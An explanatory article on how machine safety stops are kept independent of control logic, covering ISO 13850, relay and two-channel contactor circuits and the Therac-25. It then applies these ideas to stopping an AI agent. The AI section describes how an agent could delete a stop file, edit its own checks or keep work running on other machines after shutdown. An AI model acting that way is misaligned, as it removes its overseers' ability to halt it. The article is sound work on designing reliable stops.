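# How machine safety stops are kept independent of the controller, and what that would mean for stopping an AI model

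## What a machine safety stop is and what it must be independent of

A safety stop is a function that brings a machine to a safe state when a person is in danger or the machine has gone wrong. The best-known kind is the emergency stop, the red button that anyone near a machine may press. Other safety stops work without a button. For example, a switch on a guard door cuts the motor when somebody opens the door. Machines also have an ordinary stop, which their control program uses to end a cycle or wait for the next part, but it works only as long as the program does. A safety stop has to work even when the program has crashed, contains an error, or is commanding the motor to run.

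Engineers call this property independence, and over the decades they have achieved it with relays, duplicate switches and specially designed computers. Some AI models now operate computers with little supervision, and the people responsible for them want a stop that still works when the model's own behaviour is the problem. Independence can mean more than one thing, and whether the machine builders' methods can provide such a stop depends on what it must be independent of.

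### A conveyor and its stop

One example of a machine with a safety stop is a belt conveyor in a packing hall. An electric motor drives the belt, and a programmable controller runs the motor. The controller is a small industrial computer that reads sensors along the belt, runs through its program many times a second and switches its outputs on or off. One output powers the coil of a contactor, an electrically operated switch that connects the motor to its power supply and opens when the coil loses power. The controller and its program are the conveyor's control logic. The conveyor also has an emergency stop button beside the belt. If a worker's sleeve gets caught between the belt and a roller, the belt must stop when a colleague presses the button.

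The stop function is everything between the colleague's hand and the motor's power supply, and it has three parts. The button is the trigger. The logic determines what happens in response to the trigger's signal; in the simplest circuit it is just a wire. The final element, here the contactor, removes the energy that the hazard depends on. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes the same chain as a sensor that detects, logic that processes and an actuator that switches.

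The motor is usually not counted as part of the chain. DGUV, the insurers' umbrella association, explains in its guide to drive controls that leaving it out makes sense as long as a failed motor cannot create a danger, as on a level conveyor, where the motor would just stop. On a vertical lift, a failed motor or brake can drop the load, so the designer has to include both and perhaps add a second mechanical brake.

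A fault in any one part defeats the whole safety function. That includes the trigger, which is easy to forget because a person operates it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt running systems, describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button next to them, so even the best-built logic and contactor would not have helped him. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

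### What the emergency stop overrides

The international standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850, whose current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015). Its central rule is that the emergency stop must "override all other functions and operations in all operating modes of the machine". ISO (1996) stated the rule in almost the same words. However, the stop must not impair other protective functions, such as the release of trapped people or fire suppression.

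Several further requirements specify what overriding means in practice. The stop must be available at all times, and a single human action must trigger it. It then holds until somebody resets it by hand, and until then no start command may have any effect on the operations it has stopped. The reset must only permit a restart, not start the machine itself. On the conveyor, the control program may keep switching its motor output on while the button is down, but the belt stays still, even after somebody releases the button, until an operator deliberately starts it again.

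ISO 13850 also requires that people be able to decide whether to press the button without having to consider what the stop will do. The designer must therefore make sure in advance that stopping creates no new hazard. A machine that holds a heavy workpiece with a magnet, for instance, may need to keep the magnet powered while everything else is switched off. The standard treats the emergency stop as a supplement that cannot replace guards and other safeguards, presumably because an emergency stop does nothing until someone has noticed the danger.

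IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), the standard for the electrical equipment of machines known as IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories by how the motor comes to rest. In a category 0 stop, the power goes off at once and the motor coasts to a halt. In a category 1 stop, the motor keeps its power while it brakes under control and loses it at standstill. In a category 2 stop, the power stays on after standstill, as when a robot arm's motors hold it in position. ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, and the choice between them depends on the risk assessment. A light belt can coast, but a long belt with a heavy load might run on for several seconds, so braking it would be quicker.

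Braking makes a stop less independent, however. Many conveyors have a frequency converter, power electronics that set the motor's speed, and in a category 1 stop the converter does the braking. In one common version, a timer cuts the motor's torque after a fixed delay, whether or not the converter has stopped the belt. DGUV points out that nothing monitors the braking during that delay, so it can fail unnoticed. The designer has to assume that the belt may keep running for the full delay, and only the torque cut at the end is independent of the converter.

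A

 safety stop can also act at different points in the drive. The same guide lists five methods: a contactor between the mains and the converter, a contactor between the converter and the motor, a block on the pulses that switch the converter's power transistors, removal of the converter's enable signal, and a change to its speed setting. All of them can remove the motor's torque, but the first two interrupt the power itself, while a speed setting of zero works only if the converter responds correctly. According to the guide, different combinations of these methods reach different levels of reliability.

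### Priority, separate path, separate failure

Suppose the conveyor's builder wires the button to an ordinary input of the controller and writes the program to switch the motor output off whenever that input changes. This stop has *priority*, meaning that no other command can override it as long as the program runs correctly. But the button does nothing if the processor freezes with the motor output on, or if a programmer breaks the relevant line during an update.

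So the builder rewires the button, putting its contacts in the supply line to the contactor's coil. Pressing the button now interrupts the coil's current directly, and the contactor opens even if the controller keeps its output on. This stop has a *separate path*, meaning its signal never enters the controller, so a frozen processor or a bad update can't block it.

The controller and the button still operate the same contactor. The controller opens and closes it at every ordinary start and stop, perhaps hundreds of times a day, and over time the contacts can weld together. The motor then keeps running, and neither the controller nor the button can stop it. The safety stop therefore also needs *separate failure*, meaning that whatever disables the controller's way of stopping the belt leaves the safety stop intact. The usual remedy for welding is a second contactor, with a check on the position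 of both.

Duplicate channels, each a complete path from trigger to final element, can still fail together. Hauke and colleagues note that contamination, overheating or a short circuit can disable both at once. They also warn of faults present from the design stage, a large proportion of them in software. If both channels contain the same programming error, it will make both fail at the same time.

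A stop can also have priority, and quite possibly fail independently of the main controller, without its own hard-wired path. Many modern machines send the emergency stop signal to a safety controller, a programmable controller built for safety functions. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards*, a help page for such a product, instructs the user to give the emergency stop command priority over all other commands and to have the safety controller process it in every cycle. The signal therefore passes through a program, and whether that is acceptable depends on how well the maker has protected the program from its own faults and from faults in the ordinary software around it. According to the page, the ready-made emergency stop block does not check for short circuits between the button's two wires, so whoever builds the machine has to add that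 check.

### A required reliability, not a required circuit

The override rule of ISO 13850 is about priority, and for the other two meanings engineers use two standards on the control systems that carry out safety functions. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), or ISO 13849-1, covers the design of the safety-related parts of a machine's control system and grades each safety function by performance level, from a to e. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), or IEC 62061, covers the design, integration and validation of safety-related control systems for machines and grades them by safety integrity level, from 1 to 3.

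Both standards limit how often the safety function may fail dangerously, according to the risk in question. The designer may meet that limit with or without separate hardware, provided the evidence supports it. The standards therefore do not require a separate safety circuit in every case, although people sometimes describe them that way. The introduction to ISO 13849-1 allows the safety-related parts to be separate from the machine's control system or "an integral part of it", and it allows them to perform ordinary operating functions as well.

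The required level depends on the hazard. In the method that Hauke and colleagues describe, the designer asks how badly the machine could injure someone, how often and how long people are exposed, and whether they could still get out of the way, for instance because the machine moves slowly. If the conveyor is a slow belt for light parcels that might bruise a finger, the required level is low, and a single channel made of dependable parts may reach it. A fast belt with a roller that could take off an arm, where workers reach in every hour to clear jams, requires a higher level. There is then a greater need for a structure that still stops the belt after any one part has failed. The need for redundancy therefore depends on the risk, and no clause requires it for every machine.

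The risk estimate at the start of this chain is less exact than the figures that come after it. ISO acknowledges that any method of risk estimation will show some variance because its criteria are subjective, so two competent assessors could assess the same belt and specify different circuits. Standards for particular types of machine can reduce this variance by fixing the required level.

IEC 62061 covers failures caused by worn parts and by mistakes in design or programming. It leaves specific measures against deliberate interference to a separate document on security. That is reasonable for a conveyor, whose controller may fail in many ways but does not try to bypass the stop button.

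### An AI model with a command line

On the AI side, a company might, for example, use a model to maintain the software of its web shop. The model and an agent program both run on a server that the company rents from a cloud provider. The model only takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot open a file, send a message or delete anything by itself. The agent program is conventional software that turns the model's text into action and holds the accounts and passwords that the work requires.

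The two work in a loop. The agent program sends the model a description of the task and of the commands available. The model returns text, part of it in an agreed format that marks it as a command. The agent program finds that part, runs it on the server's command line, adds the result to the text so far and sends the whole thing back to the model for the next step. If the model puts out a command to delete a folder, the folder disappears, but it is the agent program that has deleted it. (In many commercial arrangements the model runs on its developer's computers and the agent program reaches it over a network. The division of labour is the same, and the connection between them offers one more place to cut.)

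The model and the agent program together take the place of the conveyor's control logic. The trigger might be a button on an administrator's screen. The final element is whatever removes the access that the harm depends on. It could end the agent program, shut down the server, or revoke the passwords.

The comparison fails in one respect: a model with a command line may be able to disable its own stop, whereas the conveyor's controller can't rewire the button by switching its outputs on and off. Suppose the administrator's button writes a small file to the server, and the agent program checks for that file before each step and quits if it finds it. A command from the model could delete the file, or edit the agent program so that it no longer checks. This could happen without any hostile purpose, for example during a routine clean-up that removes unfamiliar files. Whether such a command succeeds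 depends on the agent program's permissions, and an agent that maintains software tends to need broad ones.

Of the properties described for the conveyor, the file gives the stop only priority at best. A separate path would have to begin outside the server, for instance in the provider's control plane, the administrative system customers use to start and shut down their machines. Separate failure would also require that the agent program have no access to anything that could disable or reverse the shutdown, such as a stored password for the control plane.

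Perez describes agentic AI as language models combined with tools, credentials, cloud infrastructure and human users, and argues that stopping it at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. The conveyor has one motor, and a single contactor can cut its power. An agent program with the right passwords may already have started work on other machines before anyone presses the button, and shutting down the first server won't stop that work.

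## Hard-wired stops and the first programmable controllers, up to 1995

Before programmable controllers, designers built the control logic of most automatic machines out of relays. A relay is a small switch that an electromagnet opens and closes, and a contactor is a similar switch built to carry motor currents. The emergency stop used the same kinds of parts as the rest of the circuit. Designers had to consider whether the stop depended on a computer only when a computer took over the rest of the control logic.

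### The series stop circuit

On a relay-era version of the conveyor, a wire runs from the control supply through the emergency stop button and then a start button to the coil of the contactor. The buttons are in series, so current reaches the coil only when both conduct. The emergency stop button is normally closed, so its contacts touch until somebody presses it and forces them apart. The start button conducts only while somebody holds it down.

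When the operator presses start, the coil pulls the contactor shut and the belt runs. The contactor also closes a small auxiliary contact in parallel with the start button, which keeps current flowing to the coil after the operator lets go. Pressing the emergency stop interrupts this current, and the motor contacts and the auxiliary contact open together. Releasing the emergency stop does not restart the belt, because current cannot reach the coil until an operator presses start again. *Safety Related Control Systems* (Scientific Technologies, 2011), a switch maker's guide that draws on draft standards of the mid-1990s, describes this latching arrangement as the most common way to prevent an unintended restart.

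A broken wire, loose terminal, burnt-out coil or power cut has the same effect as pressing the button. The circuit is therefore fail-safe, meaning that loss of power or signal stops the machine. If pressing the button instead closed a circuit to send current to a tripping device, a broken wire would go unnoticed until somebody needed the stop.

Some faults still defeat the series circuit. If a forklift crushes the cable and the button's two wires touch, current bypasses the button and pressing it does nothing. The contactor can also stick closed. Scientific Technologies treats both faults as unlikely but foreseeable. It recommends protected cable routes and regular inspection, with duplicated and monitored circuits where the risk is high enough to need them. The list of faults is short enough that an engineer can work out what each one does to the belt.

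### Three failures of an ordinary controller

Programmable controllers made it possible to change a machine's sequence without rewiring it, and they gave designers a reason to bring the stop button into the program. Scientific Technologies points out in its guide that cutting the power to a computer-controlled machine without involving its controller can damage the tool, and that the machine may behave unpredictably on restart because it has lost its command sequence. An orderly stop through the program avoids these problems. However, the company also warns that most programmable systems can fail in too many ways to be the only means of stopping a machine.

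If the conveyor's emergency stop button is only an input to the controller, the stop can fail in at least three ways.

The controller's output may itself fail, because the transistor or small relay that switches current to the contactor's coil can stick in the conducting state. The program then reads the button correctly and commands the output off, but current still flows to the coil and the belt keeps running. The operator's screen may show the motor as stopped if it displays the command rather than the contactor's state.

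The processor may also hang. Its outputs can then stay as they were on the last pass, and pressing the stop button still changes the input voltage, but no program is running to read it. The usual defence is a watchdog, a separate timer that switches the outputs off if the program stops resetting it. *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (Brazendale, 1995) describes a draft international standard that lists an external watchdog for its single-processor arrangements. A watchdog may not detect a program that keeps running but gives the wrong result.

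An edit to the program can also disable the stop button. Suppose a technician adds a slow mode for clearing jams, and in that mode the program skips the line that checks the button. The belt starts and stops normally for months, so nobody notices the mistake until the belt catches someone's sleeve during jam clearing, a colleague presses the button, and the belt keeps moving.

A button wired into the coil's supply line would have stopped the belt in all three cases. A stuck output is a random failure, so a second output might well have worked. The error in the edited program is systematic and recurs every time the machine enters that mode, even in a duplicate controller.

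Testing finds only some of these errors. Brazendale, who worked for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, thought it impossible to test a computer-based system fully, because there will always be some combination of inputs the designer has not tried. The draft standard therefore distinguished components with predictable failure modes and good failure data from components without them, such as microprocessors. For the same level of safety, it generally required the system to tolerate more faults in the less predictable components.

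The few figures from the period also suggest that people and software caused more incidents than computer hardware did. In the late 1980s, Jones's *Safety Overview of Computer Control for Chemical Plant* reviewed about fifty incident reports that HSE had collected over a few months. About half involved software problems, including unauthorised changes to the control program, and only ten per cent were traced to computer hardware faults. About a third involved maintenance, including attempts to defeat interlocks, the devices that block a machine from running under unsafe conditions. The categories overlap and the sample is small. Brazendale's later analysis of 34 incidents put most of the blame on inadequate specifications, but also warned that the numbers were too small to generalise from.

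### British guidance and a European preference

HSE published a booklet on microprocessors in industry in 1981. Bell (1986), in *Guidance on the Use of Programmable Electronic Systems*, records that HSE consulted widely on a fuller text in August 1984. In 1987 it issued its guidelines on programmable electronic systems in safety-related applications, which allowed computers in safety functions. According to Pearson (1992), in *Emergency Shut Down Systems in Onshore and Offshore Process Operations*, the criteria were a system's configuration, its reliability and the overall quality of its implementation, and the benchmark was what had been acceptable with conventional equipment. A new computer-based stop therefore had to be about as good as the relay circuit it replaced.

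Configuration here means the arrangement of parts, including duplication and the use of different designs side by side. Gaskill (1994) notes in *Safety of programmable machinery and the EC directive* that, of the three criteria, only overall quality deals fully with systematic faults, because an error in the specification passes into every part built from it. A company could therefore meet the guidelines on hardware and still have a stop that failed whenever a certain mode was active.

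The guidelines carried no legal weight of their own. An inspector who found a dangerous system could suggest a solution from them, but Jones explains that the company could choose another that was equally effective. If the company did nothing, HSE could take action over the danger under the general duties of the Health and Safety at Work Act.

Keeping the protection separate from the computer also saved work. In *Non Self Acting Safety Systems for the Process Industries*, Black uses the example of a fast machine with a guard to show how an association of large industrial equipment users applied the guidelines. The guidelines do not apply if a switch on the guard directly removes the machine's power, but they do if the switch signals a programmable system to make an orderly stop, to reduce downtime. The designer then has to assess that system. The association generally advised separating protective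 systems from control systems because this substantially reduced the assessment.

Pearson considered this separation a basic principle of safety engineering, but saw data links weakening it. By the early 1990s, plants were connecting their emergency shutdown systems to the ordinary control system so that operators could see the state of both on one screen. Some links also let operators override the shutdown system, and those links relied on software. Even a shutdown system with its own sensors, processor and valves could still be open to a command from the control system.

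For machines, the early rule on emergency stops was in the European standard for electrical equipment, EN 60204-1. Gaskill, also of HSE, cites subclause 12.3.5 of the 1993 edition. (ISO's 1996 emergency stop standard refers to the corresponding international text as IEC 204-1:1992, so the two are probably the same rule.) According to Gaskill, the subclause advised against relying on a single channel of programmable electronics for emergency stops and preferred hard-wired electromechanical components. It still allowed designers to use programmable equipment, but then required other measures such as diversity and redundancy.

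The European Machinery Directive, which became binding for new machines in January 1995, strengthened the preference for hard-wired stops in practice. A manufacturer could either argue that a machine met the directive's general safety requirements or follow the harmonised standards and be presumed to comply. Compliance was much easier to document for a hard-wired stop than for one that relied on a programmable controller.

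Later editions relaxed the preference. The 2016 edition refers designers to ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 for control functions that must survive a failure, so they can use a programmable stop if it meets the required reliability.

### The Therac-25

The best-documented case of a manufacturer replacing hardware protection with software is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by AECL, a Canadian state-owned company. It treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the target into the beam's path for X-rays, or magnets that spread the beam for electron treatment. In another position, it held a mirror for lining up the patient with a light. The great danger was that the machine would fire the strong beam with neither the target nor the spreading magnets at work in front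 of it.

Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the history from court papers and regulators' files. The previous model, the Therac-20, was an older French machine with a computer added for convenience. It kept mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the spreading of the beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and decided not to duplicate all of that hardware, so the software had to make sure the beam and the turntable matched.

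In March 1983 AECL analysed the new machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to combinations of failures. AECL left out programming errors because it assumed that testing and field use had reduced them. It gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the figure.

Eleven machines went into service, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The doses below are later estimates, and simulations at different clinics varied widely.

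| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | one or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | lost a breast and the use of an arm | never established |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | severe hip injury; died of cancer in November | never established |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | no figure; lower than in 1987 | chronic ulcer, skin grafts, minor disability | never established |
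| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | paralysis; died after five months | data-entry fault |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | about 25,000 | brain injury; died after three weeks | data-entry fault |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | died in April of complications | counter fault |

In both Tyler accidents the operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, then moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electron. The program had meanwhile begun to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to check for edits throughout that time, but a routine cleared the relevant flag too early, so it checked only during the first part of the wait. An experienced operator could finish the correction within the eight seconds. The screen then showed electron mode, and a separate part of the program moved the turntable to match, but the beam kept its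 X-ray settings. The software appears not to have checked that the turntable position matched the beam settings.

The fault in the second Yakima accident was a counter that overflowed. Before treatment, the program ran a set-up routine several hundred times, adding one to a variable on each pass. Any value other than zero meant that the program still had to check the turntable's position. The variable could hold only numbers up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at such a moment, with the turntable still in the mirror position, and the beam came on with no target in place and nothing to spread it. AECL corrected the fault by writing a fixed number into the variable instead of counting.

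The machine had an automatic shutdown, and at Tyler it worked as designed. But the software cut the beam off only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, long enough for a patient to receive a massive overdose. It then displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescribed one, because the intense beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it. The software treated this as only a pause, and one press of the "P" key restarted the beam. At the first Tyler accident the operator pressed it, as she had after many harmless pauses, and the beam hit the patient again while he was trying to get up. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

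In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended that AECL add a device, independent of the computer, to verify the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November. AECL instead improved the position switches and the way the computer read them, and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded only after four more overdoses that software alone could not assure safe operation, and it then required a hardware interlock on the turntable. The final modifications also included a circuit, independent of the computer, that cut the beam after a single excessive pulse.

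### The fault that blew fuses

The Therac-20 contained the data-entry fault too. At a radiotherapy school in Chicago, the machine had blown fuses and tripped breakers ever since the school acquired it, sometimes three times a week when a new class of students began to use it, and then not again for months. After hearing of the Tyler accidents, the school's physicist, Frank Borger, experimented with the students' unusual ways of editing entries and found that certain sequences set off the same error. The Therac-20's independent circuits blocked the beam, so Leveson and Turner call the fault there "just a nuisance".

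This is strong evidence for separate hardware, especially since nobody had built the circuits with this error in mind. They responded to a dangerous state of the beam, whatever had caused it. AECL's fix for the data-entry fault corrected only that error, and the counter fault needed its own fix. The beam shutdown circuit, which AECL had proposed after Tyler but had not yet installed in January 1987, would not have been specific to one error. An AECL quality manager told the FDA that the planned hardware and software changes would have prevented the second Yakima accident, but because the changes were to be made together, the statement does not show what the circuit alone would have done.

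The same circuits also hid the error from the people who might have corrected it. AECL reused Therac-20 routines for the new machine's electron mode. The Therac-20 had injured nobody, but that record depended on both its software and its interlocks, and AECL kept only the software. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which software runs, and that reusing a program does not carry that safety into a new system. It is less certain that the Therac-20's record persuaded AECL to drop the interlocks. In its 1983 analysis, AECL cited field use as a reason to leave out programming errors, but its quality manager apparently did not know that the new machine contained any Therac-20 routines.

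The interlocks were still worth having, because without them the Therac-20's designers would have learned of the error from burned patients. But every unexplained trip of an independent stop is a reason to investigate, since it also indicates that something upstream went wrong. The fuses in Chicago had been blowing for years, and Borger needed about two months to trace the cause once he had a reason to look.

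## Two channels and monitored contactors, from 1996

The Therac-20's independent circuits worked regardless of what its program did, but parts of such circuits can also fail. On the conveyor, pressing a button wired into the coil's supply line stops the belt only if the contactor then opens.

### The contactor that stays closed

When a contactor closes, its contacts bounce apart for a moment and an arc forms in the gap, melting a little metal on both faces. The contacts usually still separate at the next stop, but a heavy current, such as from a jammed motor or a short circuit, can melt enough metal to weld them together.

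The opposite failure, a contactor closing by itself, hardly ever happens, because nothing pulls the contactor shut without current in its coil. Engineers may therefore assume that it won't happen. Whether they could also rely on a contactor to open was controversial in the 1990s, according to *Categories for Safety-related Control Systems in Accordance with EN 954-1* (Kleinbreuer, Kreutzkampf and colleagues, 1999). Kleinbreuer and colleagues, who worked at the German institute that later published the handbook by Hauke and colleagues, thought that nobody could rule out a failure to open. They still considered contactors "well-tried", the standards' term for parts with a long record of success in similar uses.

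ISO attaches conditions to that status in its December 2025 draft of ISO 13849-2, the companion to ISO 13849-1 on validation. The designer has to consider influences such as vibration, limit the short-circuit current with a fuse or similar device, protect the circuit against overload, and take further steps against failure, such as choosing a contactor larger than the load requires. One suggested margin is to use no more than a tenth of the switching operations the contactor can electrically withstand. Several of the example circuits by Hauke and colleagues use contactors that last a million operations under motor load. On a conveyor that starts 300 times a day, such a contactor would reach that limit in eleven months.

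Larger contactors and fuses make welding rarer, but the designer still has to assume that it can happen.

### Five categories of behaviour under faults

The European standard EN 954-1, adopted in early 1996, gave engineers a common way to describe what a safety circuit does when one of its parts fails. Kleinbreuer and colleagues report that it took nearly eight years to write, partly because no national or European standard existed to build on. It also had to apply to relays, hydraulics, compressed air and computers alike. The committee therefore sorted circuits mainly by how they behave under faults, and defined five categories. (They have nothing to do with the stop categories 0, 1 and 2, which describe how a motor comes to rest.)

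| Category | Main means | After one fault | After several faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | parts suited to the load and surroundings | the stop may fail | the stop may fail |
| 1 | well-tried parts and principles | the stop may fail, but this is less likely than in B | the stop may fail |
| 2 | regular tests | the stop may fail until the next test finds the fault | the stop may fail between tests |
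| 3 | tolerance of any single fault | the stop works; the system finds some faults but not all | undetected faults may add up and disable the stop |
| 4 | tolerance of any single fault, with prompt detection | the stop works; the system finds the fault at or before the next use | the stop works even if faults that the system cannot find in time add up |

The conveyor with its button in the coil's supply line belongs in category 1, where Hauke and colleagues also place a simple start/stop circuit with an emergency stop. An ordinary programmable controller cannot reach this category, because complex electronics do not count as well-tried. In 1999 Kleinbreuer and colleagues knew of no electronic component that counted as well-tried. A maker could show from experience that a product was free of design faults, for example with ten systems in different applications, ten thousand operating hours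 and at least a year without a safety-related fault. To count as well-tried, the product also had to have very rare random failures.

Category 2 adds a test. The conveyor's controller could check after every ordinary stop that the contactor has opened, but if the contacts have welded, it has no other way to cut the power. EN 954-1 accepted a warning in such a case. Kleinbreuer and colleagues objected that the standard also required the machine to stay in a safe state until somebody repaired the fault, which takes a second way to cut the power. By 2019 the required response depended on the risk. Hauke and colleagues explain that a warning may be enough up to performance level c, while at level d a failed test must trigger a safe state.

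The tests must also be frequent, because the stop may fail unnoticed between them. Hauke and colleagues generally ask for a hundred tests for every expected use of the safety function, or about three tests a day if workers press the emergency stop once a month.

Categories 3 and 4 both require the stop to survive any single fault, and they differ mainly in how reliably the system detects that fault. Two unmonitored contactors in series could still stop the conveyor after one of them welded shut. But nobody would learn of the weld, and from then on the stop would depend on one contactor again. Category 3 requires detection only where it is "reasonably practicable", which according to Kleinbreuer and colleagues depends on the technology and on how likely and how serious an accident would be. Category 4 requires detection by the next use or, failing that, a stop that also survives further faults.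 In their institute's experience, designers could stop considering additional faults after the third.

Most circuits in category 3 have two channels, but the standard does not require them. A single part that can only fail safely would also qualify, as would a monitoring system that reacts fast enough through its own shut-off path. Hauke and colleagues point out that two copies of a program on one computer generally do not qualify, because one hardware failure can stop both.

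ISO 13849-1 kept the five categories when it replaced EN 954-1. *Approaching standard EN ISO 13849-1 by designing a basic safety function* (Baudoin and Bello, 2014), a guide from France's workplace safety institute, concludes that the newer standard kept most of the older design principles and mainly added calculations.

### Building the two-channel circuit

Suppose the conveyor is the fast one with the dangerous roller, so its builder wants an emergency stop that still works if any one contact, wire or contactor fails.

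The builder starts with the red button, which has two separate contacts that stay closed until somebody presses it. Each contact has direct opening action, which means that rigid parts, not a spring, carry the push to it. Pressing the button therefore forces even welded contacts apart, according to Siemens' *SIRIUS Safety Integrated Application Manual* (2014), a manufacturer's guide to such circuits.

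Each contact has its own wire, which runs from a safety relay to the contact and back. A safety relay is a ready-made device that monitors these loops and switches its outputs off when one of them opens, which engineers call dropping out. Siemens builds its relays for the highest safety levels with duplicate logic and duplicate output circuits, so these relays have two channels inside one housing.

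The two loops often share a cable, and a forklift that crushes it may press their wires together. A safety relay that sends test pulses through the loops can detect this, because pulses from one loop then appear in the other. Siemens calls this function cross-circuit detection.

The output side has two contactors, Q1 and Q2. The motor's power flows through the main contacts of Q1 and then those of Q2, so either contactor can stop the belt. Each coil has its own output contact on the safety relay and its own wire. If a single wire fed both coils, a short circuit between that wire and the control supply would hold both contactors closed after the safety relay had dropped out. Siemens accepts a single wire at the highest levels only if its route protects it from such a short.

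The builder now needs to know whether each contactor has really opened. The voltage at the coil does not show this, because a welded contactor has no voltage at its coil and still conducts. An ordinary auxiliary contact is not reliable enough either, since it might spring back while a main contact stays stuck. The builder therefore chooses contactors with mirror contacts. A mirror contact is an auxiliary contact whose mechanism prevents it from closing while any main contact is closed. (Small relays have a similar feature under the name of mechanically linked or force-guided contacts.)

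Another wire, the feedback loop, runs from the safety relay through the mirror contacts of Q1 and Q2 and back. It conducts only when both contactors have opened.

The safety relay switches its outputs on only if both button loops and the feedback loop conduct and an operator then presses a start button. For emergency stops at the highest levels, Siemens requires a monitored start, in which the safety relay responds to a change in the start button's signal. A start button that is jammed or taped down produces no change, so it cannot restart the belt when the emergency stop is released. The contactors open the feedback loop when they close, but the safety relay does not check the loop again until the next start.

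When a colleague of the trapped worker presses the red button, both contacts open, the safety relay drops out, both coils lose current and both contactors open. If any one contact, wire or contactor fails, the belt will still stop.

### Where the controller connects

Current flows from the control supply through the ordinary controller's output, then through the safety relay's output contacts to the coils. In normal operation the safety relay stays on, and the controller starts and stops the belt as the packing work requires.

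After an emergency stop, the controller can still switch its output on, but the safety relay's open contacts block the current, so the output can't power any motion. The controller's program can't close those contacts because no wire runs from the controller to the relay's inputs.

The controller can still contribute to safety. In one circuit by Hauke and colleagues for a machine with two guard doors, an ordinary controller reads the door switches through a second set of contacts. If it finds a fault, it can switch off both contactors through its own relay, independently of the safety relay, but it cannot override a stop.

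In the example of a hydraulic press, an ordinary controller monitors the valves that stop the press. This is acceptable in categories 3 and 4 because a failure of the monitoring does not disable the stop by itself. The press fails to stop only if three dangerous failures are present at once, including one in the monitoring. The monitoring can therefore be simpler than the parts it checks.

### Five faults in the circuit

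The table follows five faults through the conveyor's circuit, on the assumption that the safety relay has cross-circuit detection.

| Fault | Does the belt stop? | When does the fault come to light? | What blocks the next start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller output stuck on | yes, when somebody presses the button | at the next ordinary stop, when the belt keeps running | nothing in the safety circuit |
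| Broken wire in a button loop | yes, at once, without a press | immediately | the open button loop |
| Short between the two button loops | yes, at once, without a press | immediately | cross-circuit detection |
| One contactor welded | yes, the other contactor opens | at the next attempt to start the safety relay | the open feedback loop |
| Both contactors welded | no | when the belt fails to stop | the open feedback loop, but the belt is already running |

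The safety circuit still works when a controller output is stuck on, but it doesn't detect the fault. If the output is still stuck after an emergency stop, the belt will move as soon as an operator presses the start button, even if the program has commanded it to stay still. The start button should therefore be where the operator can see the whole belt.

A broken wire is as harmless in this circuit as in the relay-era one. A break in the feedback loop does not stop a running belt, but it prevents the next start.

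Without cross-circuit detection, a short between the button loops could go unnoticed for years, because pressing the button would still open both contacts and the stop would work. But if one contact later failed to open, current through it could reach both channels and keep the safety relay on. Siemens warns that a two-channel emergency stop may then fail even though only one contact is faulty.

A single welded contactor is more dangerous than it looks in the table, because it goes unnoticed during ordinary stops. If Q1 has welded, the controller still stops the belt every time through Q2. The safety relay stays on during these stops and does not check the feedback loop. If nobody presses the emergency stop for a year, Q2 may switch the full motor current alone for most of that time, hundreds of times a day, until it welds too.

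The check therefore has to be frequent. Hauke and colleagues cite minimum test frequencies for relays and contactors of once a month at performance level e and once every twelve months at level d in category 3. They prefer automatic tests because experience shows that people often neglect manual ones, from idleness, pressure of work or poor organisation. The conveyor's builder could have the safety relay switch off at the end of every shift, so that the first start of the next shift includes the check.

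How often the check happens may decide the category. Hauke and colleagues describe two very similar circuits, each with a safety relay and two monitored contactors or contactor relays. They place the first, in which a guard door opens about once an hour, in category 4, and the second, an emergency stop circuit that operates about twice a month, in category 3. They do not explain the difference, but they assume that the monitoring in the second circuit finds a smaller share of the faults, presumably because it operates much less often.

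Another of their circuits detects a welded contactor without waiting for the next start. A single contactor does all the ordinary switching, once a minute for sixteen hours a day, and a monitoring module checks whether it opens when it should. If it doesn't, the module trips an upstream circuit-breaker, which cuts the motor's power. The machine keeps running until the module and breaker react, so the designer has to allow for that delay. The breaker rarely operates, and staff have to test it by hand. Hauke and colleagues recommend replacing the contactor after 3.7 years.

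### Faults that the designer may exclude

The conceivable faults in a circuit are unlimited, so a designer has to decide which ones to consider. Excluding a fault means treating it as impossible and recording why. Hauke and colleagues say to consider whether the fault is far less likely than others, whether general technical experience supports excluding it, and what the application and its hazard require. Designers need not assume that two unrelated faults occur at the same moment, but if one fault causes another, the two count as a single fault that the circuit has to survive.

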